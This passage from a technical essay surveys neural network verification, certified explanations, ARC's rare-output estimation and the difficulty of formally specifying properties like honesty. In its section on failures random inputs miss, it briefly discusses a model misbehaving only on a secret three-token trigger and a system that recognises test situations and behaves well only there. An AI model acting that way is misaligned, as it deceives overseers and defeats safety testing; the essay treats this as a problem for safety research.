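where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, then R is 0.64. The formula works because moving the input also moves its cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily. Whatever f computes, a shift of 0.3 can't lower the top label's probability from 0.9 to less than 0.75, and a shift of less than 0.64 can't bring it down to 0.5.

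The guarantee needs no assumption about where inputs come from or how f works, and f can be any size. The only randomness is the noise the user adds. But the user has to estimate p_A from samples, which leaves a small chance of a wrong certificate and limits the radius. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p_A is at least 0.997 at 95% confidence, and R can be at most 2.75σ. A million copies would raise the limit only to about 4.5σ. Adding more noise gives a larger radius, but f then has to classify noisier images.

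A radius of 1 allows an attacker to change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over all 150,528 values in a VGG-16 input image, each value changes by less than one level.

The certificate is also limited for model introspection because it applies to g, a vote over many runs of f. It doesn't show which neurons of f produce a decision, or that f alone would give the same label.

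### Explanations and circuits with an error rate

Attribution methods score how much each pixel influenced a decision, but small changes to an image can alter the scores. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) treats the map of scores as a segmentation, with each pixel given a label such as "important" or "unimportant". Smoothing these labels gives a certificate for each pixel, whereas earlier work gave one bound for the whole image. Each certificate needs a very high confidence level because there are so many of them. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176, and at 95% confidence for each, about 2,500 could be wrong.

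This certifies that the explanation is stable, but a stable explanation can still be false. A method that marked the same corner of every image as important would pass at any radius. A sufficient explanation is a stronger claim, because it guarantees the network's decision.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, argue that earlier certificates of stability depend on heavily smoothed classifiers and are often too conservative. They propose *soft stability*, a probabilistic guarantee they can estimate from samples for any model and any attribution method. Sampling keeps the amount of computation low, because by a standard bound 738 samples are enough to estimate any probability to within 0.05 at 95% confidence, however large the model. They tested the method on vision and language tasks and found that mild smoothing balances accuracy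 and stability better than heavy smoothing.

Accepting a high probability instead of a proof changes which explanations qualify. The earlier score, 2·x₁ + x₂ − x₃, gives a "positive" decision when it is above 0.5, as it is for the input (1, 1, 0). If only x₂ stays fixed and the other two features take random values between 0 and 1, the decision stays positive 94% of the time. At a threshold of 90%, {x₂} would count as an explanation, although it omits x₁, the feature with the largest effect. The input (0, 1, 1) has the same x₂ but scores 0, so its decision is not positive.

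*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turned three expectations about circuits into statistical tests: the circuit preserves the model's behaviour, the behaviour is located in the circuit, and the circuit has no unnecessary parts. The tests were applied to six circuits from the literature. Synthetic circuits, which people had coded into a model, came close to the ideal, while circuits discovered in transformers met the criteria to varying degrees. Such tests are better at exposing a bad circuit than at confirming a good one, since a circuit may pass only because there were too few samples to reveal its errors.

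### Presuming independence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights instead of from samples. It starts from the *presumption of independence*, which means treating two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection.

In the running example, suppose x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The first neuron is on half the time and the second a quarter of the time. Assuming they are independent gives an estimate of 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 for the probability that both are on. The true probability is 1/4, because the second neuron is on only when the first is. Someone who notices this can revise the estimate. A proved bound never needs such a correction, but it may be too loose to use.

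A compact proof failed because of the 100 leftover terms, each 0.01 or −0.01. If we assume their signs are unrelated, the estimated chance that they add up to at least 0.5 is about 3 in 10 million.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example with much smaller probabilities. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If they are independent, all three hold with probability 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring each condition separately takes about 3 million samples in total, while observing a catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸. But if the conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the estimate.

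The Alignment Research Center (ARC) answers that a large discrepancy always has a structural reason, which someone could in principle find and supply to the estimator as "advice". In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC acknowledges that an estimate without the right advice could be terrible, and that it does not yet fully understand how to find and use the structure in any non-trivial case. The advice might also be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, so ARC is seeking only an algorithm that can use the advice, not an explanation that people can read.

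### Estimating rare outputs of small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares several methods for estimating how often a particular token would be a model's top prediction for the next token, in cases where the answer was known. The tests used three transformers, with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, and eight artificial kinds of input, such as random Python tokens followed by a colon.

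They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind to get the true probabilities. They then selected 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would usually not produce a given token even once.

Two of the methods use *importance sampling*, which searches for inputs that produce the token and then corrects the estimate for the bias this introduces. In the running example, f(x) exceeds 0.499 only for x between 0.499 and 0.501, which is 0.1% of the interval. Sampling only between 0.4 and 0.6 raises that share to 1%. This range is a tenth of the whole interval, so multiplying by 0.1 gives the correct answer of 0.1%.

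A third method applies the presumption of independence. It records the model's final activations on random inputs and splits each into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and one containing the rest. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The two parts are uncorrelated by construction, but they may still depend on each other in ways that correlation doesn't measure.

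Both importance sampling methods beat this one, which beat a fourth method that fits a bell curve. The fourth method was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that don't search, because searching sometimes can't work. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, for example, finding an input that gives a chosen hash is practically impossible, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of that hash's probability.

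The scores somewhat overstate how well all the methods work. Many estimates were exactly zero, where the error measure is undefined, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that those probabilities would be unavailable in a real deployment. Their own measure is finite even when an estimate is zero, and it lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

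They also introduced a method that approaches the rare event in stages. For example, a probability of one in a million can be split into six steps that each succeed one time in ten. When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, the staged method beat the independence method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the independence method could win because it tends to overestimate. Someone looking for catastrophic failures may prefer to overestimate their probability than to underestimate it.

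This work covers only single tokens and small models. Wu and Hilton note that a developer could filter out an unwanted token, and that dangerous behaviours are more likely to involve long texts or a series of actions. They also used inputs whose tokens were chosen independently, unlike those in real text.

### Beating sampling on networks nobody has trained

ARC's main result since then concerns networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output over Gaussian inputs without running it. They start from the known input distribution and calculate approximate averages, variances and correlations for each layer from those of the layer before. In a wide network, each neuron's input is the sum of many small contributions, so it stays close to a bell curve. If a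 ReLU's input follows the standard bell curve, for example, its average output is about 0.40. The more detailed versions of the method also track the main departures from the bell curve.

For a fixed depth and a small enough target error, the method's best version reduces computation relative to sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLUs. With 256 neurons per layer, the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four, but for eight, its most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the method often takes longer to run than sampling.

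It did particularly well on rare events. For probabilities of around two in a million, its typical error was under 30% when it used as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. Those probabilities are about 100 times too small for that many samples to detect.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular complicated relationships between neurons important, and that the current method would ignore them. ARC hopes to handle trained networks by starting from the random network and updating the advice after every training step, but has not yet shown how.

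Depth is a problem even in untrained networks. ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd set up a contest to find better estimators for random networks, and ARC said it strongly expected that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in the first phase, on networks with 32 layers, tended to be variations of sampling. The second phase, open until 17 October 2026, uses wider networks with 16 layers to give ARC's approach a better chance.

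### Failures that random inputs miss

The main objection to all average-case guarantees is that the inputs people worry about may be rare, or an attacker may be searching for them. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt begins with three particular tokens. With a vocabulary of 48,262, a random prompt begins that way about once in 10¹⁴ times. No feasible number of random tests would find the behaviour, but anyone who knows the three tokens can trigger it every time. Even without an attacker, rare failures add up when a model is used heavily. A million clean tests put the failure rate below 3 in a million, which still allows 3,000 failures in a billion uses.

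The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* makes the same objection to sampling, arguing that a highly intelligent system may recognise a test situation and behave well in it, however many tests people run. Smoothing is less vulnerable because it covers every change within its radius, but like sampling, it would not cover a three-token trigger. A proof about a small region around ordinary prompts would not cover one either.

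Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution wide enough to include anything the model might meet in deployment. If this distribution gives every input at least a millionth of the probability it has in deployment, the failure rate in deployment is at most a million times the test rate. Guaranteeing a deployment rate below one in a billion therefore requires a test rate below 10⁻¹⁵. Sampling can't establish a rate that small, which is why ARC wants estimators that don't depend on observing a failure. A developer could also train the model to lower the estimate, and so reduce the chance of a failure that nobody has observed.

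This would work only if the estimator could recognise the dangerous mechanism in the weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that someone might be able to scramble a network so thoroughly that no efficient method could learn more from its weights than from its outputs. ARC proposes watching the structure form during training, but this doesn't help an outsider who receives only the finished network. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director gives the organisation about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and "less than 50-50" odds that explanations are not much harder to find than the behaviours they explain.

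## Would faster solvers be enough?

The developers of VeriX and Hadad and colleagues expect their methods to reach larger networks as verifiers improve. Whether that is realistic depends on two quantities:

total cost = number of queries × average cost per query

A faster solver reduces the time per query but not the number of queries, which depends on what someone wants to find out. GPT-2 small has 12 MLP layers with 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 neurons. Suppose a verifier could settle any query about them in 45 seconds, the limit Hadad and colleagues used for their small vision networks. The deletion algorithm would finish in 19 days. Repeating it until no single neuron can be removed could take 680 million queries, or about 970 years. A binary search would need only 16 queries, or 12 minutes, but the circuit it finds could still contain thousands of unnecessary neurons.

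A solver 1,000 times faster would cut the 970 years to about one, so speed helps a great deal if each query is feasible to begin with. But the 45 seconds per query is an assumption, and no verifier comes close to that speed for a network like GPT-2.

### What a thousandfold speedup buys

In the worst case, the time needed to solve a query doubles with each unstable neuron. If a solver can handle u unstable neurons in an hour, a solver that is s times faster can handle u + log₂ s in the same time. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, a thousandfold speedup lets the solver handle about ten more neurons, and a millionfold speedup about 20 more.

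Actual queries are rarely this hard. On its hardest ACAS Xu property, Reluplex needed an average of about 37,000 splits per proved network. That is roughly how many it would need to try every combination for 15 neurons, although each network has 300. Tjeng and colleagues' two MNIST networks with the same architecture suggest even slower growth. One had 425 more unstable neurons than the other and took 39 times as long, so the time doubled about once every 80 neurons. At that rate, a thousandfold speedup would let a solver handle about 800 more unstable neurons, compared with ten if the time doubled with every neuron. Two networks with different training are weak evidence for a growth rate, but the benefit of a faster solver depends heavily on that rate.

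Better bounds can slow the growth in the number of cases a verifier has to check, which faster hardware can't do. Suppose a verifier has to split 30 neurons, which gives 2³⁰ cases, about a billion. If tighter bounds settle half of those neurons without splitting, 2¹⁵ cases remain, about 33,000. This makes the check about 33,000 times faster on the same machine, compared with 1,000 times faster from a machine with 1,000 times the speed.

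### Questions that stay hard with a perfect verifier

Verification is NP-complete, but some questions about explanations and circuits are harder. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that is quick to check, which for a verification query is a counterexample.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied ReLU networks whose inputs are all 0 or 1. They proved that checking whether a given set of features is sufficient is coNP-complete, which means that "no" is the answer with quick evidence, since one input with a different label refutes the set. Deciding whether a sufficient set of at most k features exists is harder. If someone proposes a set of five pixels, nobody can confirm it by running the network once. Confirming it takes a full verification query, because the question has two layers:

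Is there a set S such that, for every way of filling in the other features, the label stays the same?

Questions of this form belong to a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which contains the problems that would be in NP if computers could answer any NP question in a single step.

This matters because SAT solvers, integer-programming solvers and verifiers all search for one solution to a list of constraints. A program could turn the question above into such a list by copying the constraints once for every possible input, but 784 black-or-white pixels would need up to 2⁷⁸⁴ copies. Instead, two solvers can take turns, with one proposing a set and the other looking for a counterexample. Hadad and colleagues' search for the smallest circuits works in a similar way. The number of rounds can grow exponentially, and a faster verifier doesn't reduce it. Under standard assumptions, even a verifier that answered instantly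 couldn't guarantee finding the smallest set in a polynomial number of queries.

Finding circuits follows the same pattern. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved that finding a small circuit that matches the network on one input is NP-complete. Running a candidate circuit once checks whether it matches, so a SAT solver can do the whole search. If the circuit has to match the network on every input, the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and a researcher can no longer write it as one SAT problem of reasonable size.

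Restricting the question to realistic inputs doesn't make it easier in general. An explanation of why an image shows a 0 shouldn't depend on what happens when the free pixels form part of a cat. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) therefore adds a second model, a detector that identifies realistic inputs. In the earlier example, the score is 2·x₁ + x₂ − x₃, each feature is 0 or 1, and the decision is "positive" when the score is above 0.5. For the input (1, 1, 0), fixing x₂ alone isn't sufficient, because (0, 1, 1) scores 0. But if x₁ is 1 in every realistic input where x₂ is 1, the detector rules out (0, 1, 1), the score can't fall below 2, and {x₂} becomes a sufficient explanation.

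The detector has to recognise realistic inputs, which can be harder than the original classification. Amir and colleagues proved that adding a detector makes a simple model as hard to explain as the detector itself. Finding the smallest sufficient set for a linear model takes polynomial time without a detector, but is Σ₂ᵖ-complete when the detector is a neural network. If the model is already a neural network, the complexity class stays the same. A solver can merge the model and the detector into one network, but every query then involves a larger network.

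| Question about a neural network | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Does some input in the region break the property? | NP-complete |
| Is this set of features sufficient? | coNP-complete |
| Does a sufficient set of at most k features exist? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does one exist if only realistic inputs count? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does a circuit of limited size match the network on one input? | NP-complete |
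| Does a circuit of limited size match it on every input? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the free features give a "positive" decision? | #P-complete |

The last row concerns #P, the class of problems that require counting solutions. Barceló and colleagues note that most researchers believe #P is harder than Σ₂ᵖ. Yet a few hundred random samples give a good estimate of the share of "positive" decisions, so accepting an approximate answer avoids a difficulty that no known solver could remove.

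Few people need the smallest explanation, and the deletion algorithm finds a minimal one with a single query per feature, so these results are less discouraging than they look. Adolfi and colleagues also identify easier versions of the circuit problem, including the search for a quasi-minimal circuit. More recent work shows how to find the smallest explanations efficiently for neural additive models, and for models whose features interact only within separate small groups. Each of these approaches either returns an answer that may not be the smallest or restricts which features can interact. The complexity classes also describe only the worst case, and Amir and colleagues acknowledge that the results may differ for particular models. In practice, the amount of computation needed for a single query is the bigger obstacle.

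### The record since 2017

Solvers have improved a lot by one measure. PyRAT is at least 3,000 times faster per network than Reluplex on the ACAS Xu property that took Reluplex days, because of both better algorithms and newer hardware.

Network size has grown even more. VGG-16 has over 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network. If each unstable neuron had doubled the solving time, a speedup of 3,000 would have made room for fewer than 12 extra unstable neurons. So most of the growth in size probably comes from bounds that make splits unnecessary, and from easier questions. This is the best argument for the solver view, because it shows that researchers have repeatedly found ways to avoid the worst case.

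It's harder to say how much of the progress is due to graphics cards. Comparisons on one machine isolate the effect of algorithms. Tjeng and colleagues made their verifier 1,300 times faster just by computing tighter bounds for each neuron. On the neural controller benchmark, clipping reduced the number of subproblems, which doesn't depend on hardware, by a factor of 27. But the thousandfold speedup that Wang and colleagues reported for β-CROWN came from both a new way to compute bounds and a move to graphics cards. To separate the effects of hardware and algorithms on ACAS Xu, someone would have to run Reluplex on a current machine and PyRAT on an old one.

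The competition results can't separate the effect of hardware from the effect of code, because each tool runs on only one type of machine. The organisers offered the same three types in 2025 and 2026, but not every tool stayed on the same type. Kaulen and colleagues list PyRAT on the machine without a graphics card in 2025, and in 2026 it ran on one with a card. Any change in its results therefore combines the effects of new hardware and new code.

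The scores are even less useful for measuring progress over time, because the organisers rescale them to the best result on each benchmark. They measure only how far a tool is behind its rivals. The main track also grew from 16 benchmarks to 24. A benchmark enters the main track if at least half of the participating teams vote for it. In 2025, VGG-16, the vision transformers and the drone controller were outside it.

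The queries also change, so a tool that settles 94% of them one year and 90% the next could still have improved. For the CIFAR-100 benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team kept only two of the four networks it had used in 2022. Relusplitter's designers say that many older benchmarks have become either too easy or too hard to tell modern verifiers apart.

NeuralSAT's fall from second place to fourth is weak evidence of how fast the other tools improved, even if its own code didn't change between the two competitions. Both competition reports list exactly the same version of the code, although the later report may have copied the entry. But the benchmarks differed, new rivals entered, and wrong answers carried large penalties, all of which could have affected the ranking.

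The record for attention is short and shows no improvement. The vision transformer benchmark dates from 2023 and had the same two networks in 2025 and 2026. Excluding ACT's unconfirmed results, solvers proved about 61% of transformer queries in both years.

AI systems might speed up solver development. Vibecheck, which Claude Code largely wrote, beat tools that teams had developed for years. This suggests that good engineering is starting to require less human effort. Vibecheck mostly combines known techniques, though, and its developers describe its method for splitting on graphics cards as only "maybe new". It proved no more of the vision transformer queries than α,β-CROWN did. Progress on those queries probably depends on finding tighter bounds for attention, which is a research problem as well as an engineering one.

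### Fourteen million times larger

Mistral Large 4, a language model from October 2026, has about 1.05 trillion parameters, roughly 14 million times as many as the larger of the competition's two vision transformers. Even at one byte per parameter, its weights would fill 44 graphics cards with 24 GB each, the kind most tools in the competition used, leaving no room for bounds.

The work also grows faster than the number of parameters. CROWN computes bounds for a hidden neuron by working backwards through all the earlier layers. If every layer becomes ten times wider, there are ten times as many neurons to bound and a hundred times as many weights to work through for each, so one round of bounds takes about 1,000 times as long. If the whole gap of 14 million came from width, one round would take about 50 billion times as long. The growth is still polynomial, and faster ways to compute bounds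 could reduce it.

However, parameter count is a poor measure of difficulty, as VGG-16, the drone controller and other benchmarks show. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. In MetaRoom, an indoor-robot benchmark, networks with up to 7.4 million parameters must recognise an object while the camera moves. According to Ladner and colleagues, these movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. The cersyve benchmark's networks, by contrast, have at most 4,000 parameters, but the safety property has to hold for every state the controlled system can be in.

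Existing proofs about language models cover tiny regions. Zhang and colleagues' regions for GPT-2 small would have to be about 14 to 33 times as wide in every direction to include even one token replacement.

Depth can matter more than width because looseness in the bounds compounds from layer to layer. If each layer made the bounds 1.5 times looser, three layers would make them 3.4 times looser, and 50 layers about 600 million times. Bounds that loose prove nothing, even if a computer can produce them quickly, and splitting helps only if it tightens them faster than the layers loosen them. In a related theoretical result, Barceló and colleagues proved that some questions about explanations are harder for deep networks than for shallow ones, on a finer scale of difficulty than the classes in the table.

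The type of nonlinearity also matters, so a transformer the same size as the one in the competition would probably be harder to verify if it used the usual layer normalisation.

Training can even make one network's resistance to large image changes easier to verify than another's resistance to small ones. Konstantin Kaulen trained two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, one to withstand changes of 2/255 per pixel and the other 8/255. α,β-CROWN timed out on 6.6% of the images for the smaller changes and 1.3% for the larger ones. The network trained for larger changes was also much less accurate, classifying 57% of unaltered images correctly compared with 84% for the other. In Ladner and colleagues' report, Kaulen warns that complete verification is becoming "a major computational bottleneck" for such networks, which have only seven layers and no attention.

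### A test that could settle the dispute

Researchers could measure whether solvers are closing the gap by testing verifiers every year on a fixed set of transformers of increasing size. The smallest might have 100,000 parameters, and each one after it ten times as many as the last, up to the size of GPT-2 small. All of them should be trained in the ordinary way and keep layer normalisation. The queries should stay the same each year, and the regions should be wide enough to include at least one real change of wording. Some queries should be about circuits, since a verifier that handles outputs well may still be poor at comparing two copies of a network.

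The designers would have to choose the queries without using any competing tool as a filter, and include some with known answers to catch false proofs. They should also run each year's best tool on the next year's hardware, and the new tools on the old hardware. Comparing the four results would show how much of any improvement came from algorithms.

The upper rungs would be impossible at first, so teams might not vote to include them in the competition's main track. But the ladder can be run outside the competition, because in 2026 the organisers published their evaluation platform, which lets anyone run the same kind of tests on their own server.

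The most useful result to track would be the size of the largest transformer on which verifiers settle, say, half of the queries. If that size grew tenfold every year, verifiers would get from the current benchmark to Mistral Large 4 in about seven years. If it only doubled every year, they would need 24, and leading models would probably have grown in the meantime. If verifiers became much faster on the smaller transformers but never reached the next size up, that would be strong evidence that speed alone isn't enough.

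## Can the question about the model be written down?

Even a perfect solver needs someone to supply a property and an input region in mathematical form. People can supply both for some networks, but nobody has yet done so for claims such as "the model represents honesty" or "no part of the model pursues a hidden aim".

### A dosing network with a full specification

Vancomycin is an antibiotic for severe infections, but it can damage the kidneys if too much builds up in the blood. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a network to choose a dose every 12 hours. Its five inputs are the drug's concentration in the blood, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and its hidden layers have 128 and 64 ReLUs. They wanted to prove that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however long the treatment lasts.

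A verifier can't answer this directly, because a query covers one decision and a treatment can include any number of doses. Sirman and colleagues therefore started from a standard equation for the concentration at time t after a dose D:

C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V·(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

Here kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, and V is the volume it spreads through. The concentration rises to a peak and then falls, and for any one patient the peak is proportional to the dose. If the body absorbs the drug twice as fast as it eliminates it, for example, the peak is D/(2V). When the concentration is already c, the network's next dose f(c) is safe if

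c + f(c)/(2V) ≤ the safe limit

This condition has no exponentials and concerns a single decision, so the verifier Marabou can check it for every patient aged 18 to 89 who weighs 50 to 100 kg, within set ranges for the other inputs. Sirman and colleagues then used Rocq, a proof assistant, to prove that any network meeting the condition stays within the limit after any number of doses, provided each dose peaks before the next one.

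This property is unusually easy to write down because the network receives the concentration as an input, but it leaves out things a doctor would care about. For example, a network that never gave any drug would satisfy it. The theorem's total includes only the doses the network gives, so it omits any drug in the blood at the start, even though the starting concentration can be as high as the limit. Giving the network measured concentrations instead of calculated ones would probably fix this. The equation also assumes that patients swallow the drug, but hospitals give vancomycin through a drip for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. People have to check that the definitions fit the patient, because Rocq can only check that the conclusion follows from those definitions.

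### Where a claim about honesty stops being formal

A similar query about honesty might ask whether the following holds for every text x in a set X:

x is an honest statement exactly when w·h(x) > t

The model's weights determine h(x), the activations of some layer. Someone has to supply the direction w, the threshold t, the set X and a definition of "honest".

The hardest part is defining the property in question, such as honesty. A statement is honest if the speaker believes it, so a model that repeats an error from its training data isn't lying. A formal definition of honesty therefore needs a formal definition of what the model believes, which is also a question about its insides. Researchers usually work instead with a list of labelled examples, which covers only the cases on the list.

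Researchers can get w and t by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations. But the probe may learn something other than honesty that separates the examples equally well. If every dishonest example comes from a role-play, a direction that detects role-play will pass every test. A verifier could prove how the probe's output changes over a region, but it would need the missing definition of honesty to prove that the probe detects honesty.

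The set X still has to be defined. There are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, and nearly all of them are gibberish, for which the word "honest" has no meaning. Restricting X to realistic texts requires a mathematical definition of a realistic text.

"No part of the model pursues a hidden aim" is harder still, since it covers every combination of components and every possible aim. "Pursues" refers to what the model would do in situations it hasn't encountered, and "hidden" to what it would disclose if asked. A developer could write down a specific behaviour, such as sending a password to an outside address, and try to prove that the model never does it. Such a proof would be useful, but the model could still pursue a hidden aim in some other way.

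### The gap between vectors and what they mean

Even simple concepts lose some of their meaning when they are encoded as numbers. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call this the *embedding gap*. Suppose a form has a yes-or-no question, and the network receives 0 for yes and 1 for no. Verifiers usually let the input take any value from 0 to 1, so a proof can fail because of what the network does at 0.97, which no user can enter. Allowing only 0 and 1 avoids this, but adds cases for the verifier to check. Text has the same problem. In safeNLP, for example, a counterexample may not correspond to any real sentence.

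The opposite error is to leave out inputs that do occur. Cordeiro and colleagues note that there is usually no precise definition of the inputs a network will receive in use, so people use small regions around the training examples. Geng and colleagues used activation patterns to describe a larger region, but a pattern reflects what the network has learned, including its mistakes.

Specification languages such as Vehicle and CAISAR let people state a property in the terms of the original problem, and then translate that statement into queries for a verifier. Sirman and colleagues used Vehicle to write their ranges in kilograms and degrees, along with the conversion to the rescaled numbers that the network receives. This prevents many mistakes. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics can take a couple of thousand lines in the original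 VNN-LIB format. But somebody still has to define the property before these languages can translate it.

### Taking the concept from another model

In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024), Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues tried to get the definitions from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. They wanted to check whether the image classifier ResNet18 reaches its decisions for sensible reasons. One of their rules is that if the classifier predicts "truck", the image should show wheels more strongly than ears.

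They obtained a vector for each concept by averaging CLIP's vectors for several captions that mention it. They also trained a linear map that translates ResNet18's final activations into CLIP's. If z is the translated activation, and q_wheels and q_ears are the two concept vectors scaled to length 1, the rule requires

z·q_wheels > z·q_ears

This inequality and the classifier's last layer are both linear, so a solver could check each rule within seconds. The proof leaves out the earlier layers and covers a box of activations instead of a set of images.

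The rules held only in small regions. Mangal and colleagues first used one box that contained the activations of every image the classifier labels "truck", and found violations. They then divided the images into 11 groups with a box for each, which reduced the violations. But the only boxes where every rule held had each shrunk to a single point. The researchers suspect that many violations come from activations inside the boxes that no real image produces.

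All three gaps from the honesty example reappear here. The proof assumes that CLIP represents the concept correctly, that the linear map locates it correctly and that the box contains the right inputs. The map is imperfect, since one photograph of a plane that CLIP recognised correctly was classified as a ship when the map translated ResNet18's activations. Mangal and colleagues say that their verification is sound only relative to the way they represent concepts.

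Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, object that CLIP can blur similar concepts, such as a circle and an octagon. They train a small detector for each concept on the network's own hidden layers, then search for inputs that break rules such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign". To make the search possible, they replace true and false with scores between 0 and 1. If the detectors give 0.9 for red and 0.8 for octagonal, and the network gives 0.3 for stop sign, one common formula puts the violation at 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.3), or about 0.5. A gradient search then changes the image to increase the violation.

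They report that retraining networks on the images found this way made them about as robust as ordinary adversarial training did, and removed more of their unwanted biases. The method finds violations but can't prove that there are none. An apparent violation may also come from an error in the detector, for example if the search has turned the sign grey and the detector still classifies it as red.

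Some networks must make their decisions through named concepts, which makes rules about the concepts easy to check. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) describes how standard tools could prove that such a model never predicts "pigeon" or "white wings" when it predicts "black wings". That proof would cover only how the model's predictions relate to one another, not whether they are correct about the bird. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) points out that these models give no way to verify that a concept means what people intend. It ties each concept to visual examples that people can inspect, so a person still has to judge whether the meaning is right.

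### Letting a generator define realistic inputs

For cameras, researchers have made more progress by training a second network to produce the images. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) studied a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. A generator produces an image of 8 by 16 pixels from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that account for other variation. Joining the generator to the controller gives one network with four inputs instead of 128, and every point in its input region represents a runway scene.

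The verifier proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from a large range of starting positions, and that from any position on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees it gets close to the centre within 16 seconds. Both results hold only for images the generator can produce. To measure how much this leaves out, the study computed the distance from each of the 10,000 training images to the nearest image the generator could make. But the training images came from a flight simulator and showed 200 metres of one runway, so the measurement doesn't cover a wet runway or a dirty lens. The first verification results revealed that the generator often made flawed images near the edge of its input range, so the study narrowed that range. This was reasonable, but it shows that people still decide which images count as realistic.

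Verifying the image generators in the verification competition requires defining a correct image as well as a realistic one. Ladner and colleagues explain that a second network estimates the distance to the vehicle in the generated image, and the property requires this estimate to be close to the requested distance. A proof therefore shows that the two networks are consistent, but the image could still show the vehicle at the wrong distance if the estimate is wrong.

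Generators are improving. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents one built from operations that verifiers handle well. It reproduced unseen camera frames more faithfully than older generators with up to 130 times as many parameters. The paper also presents a verification procedure. On an emergency braking task with an older generator, the procedure settled every starting state, whereas the best previous verifier had left 38% undecided. With the new generator, it settled over 80% of the states in a colour version of the task that nobody had reported verifying before.

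It is less clear how this would work for text. The best generators of realistic text are language models, so the verifier would have to handle a second network about as large as the first. A language model also gives almost every string some small probability, so someone would have to choose how probable a string must be to count as realistic.

### Self-reports as a test case

Asking a language model what it is doing might avoid these problems, but to rely on its self-reports, people would need to know that they track its internal states. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) with a method called *concept injection*. To get a vector for a concept such as "ocean", he recorded a model's activations when it was asked about that word and subtracted its average activations for other words. He added this vector to the model's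 activations during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models in the test, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. The model had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so that it couldn't infer the answer from its own words. In 100 control runs without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. By the 3/n rule, its false alarm rate is below about 3% under those conditions.

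Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, also found a success rate of 20% with a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model could classify the strength of an injection into four levels with up to 70% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), Fonseca Rivera fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model and raised its accuracy from 0.4% to 85% on concepts it hadn't been trained to detect, at one injection strength.

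This is easier to formalise than honesty, because the experimenter chooses the internal state and knows exactly where it is. Let v_c be the vector for concept c and α the strength of the injection. A proof would have to show that for every prompt x in a set X, every concept c on a list and every α in a range:

- if the experimenter adds α·v_c, the answer names c
- if the experimenter adds nothing, the answer reports nothing

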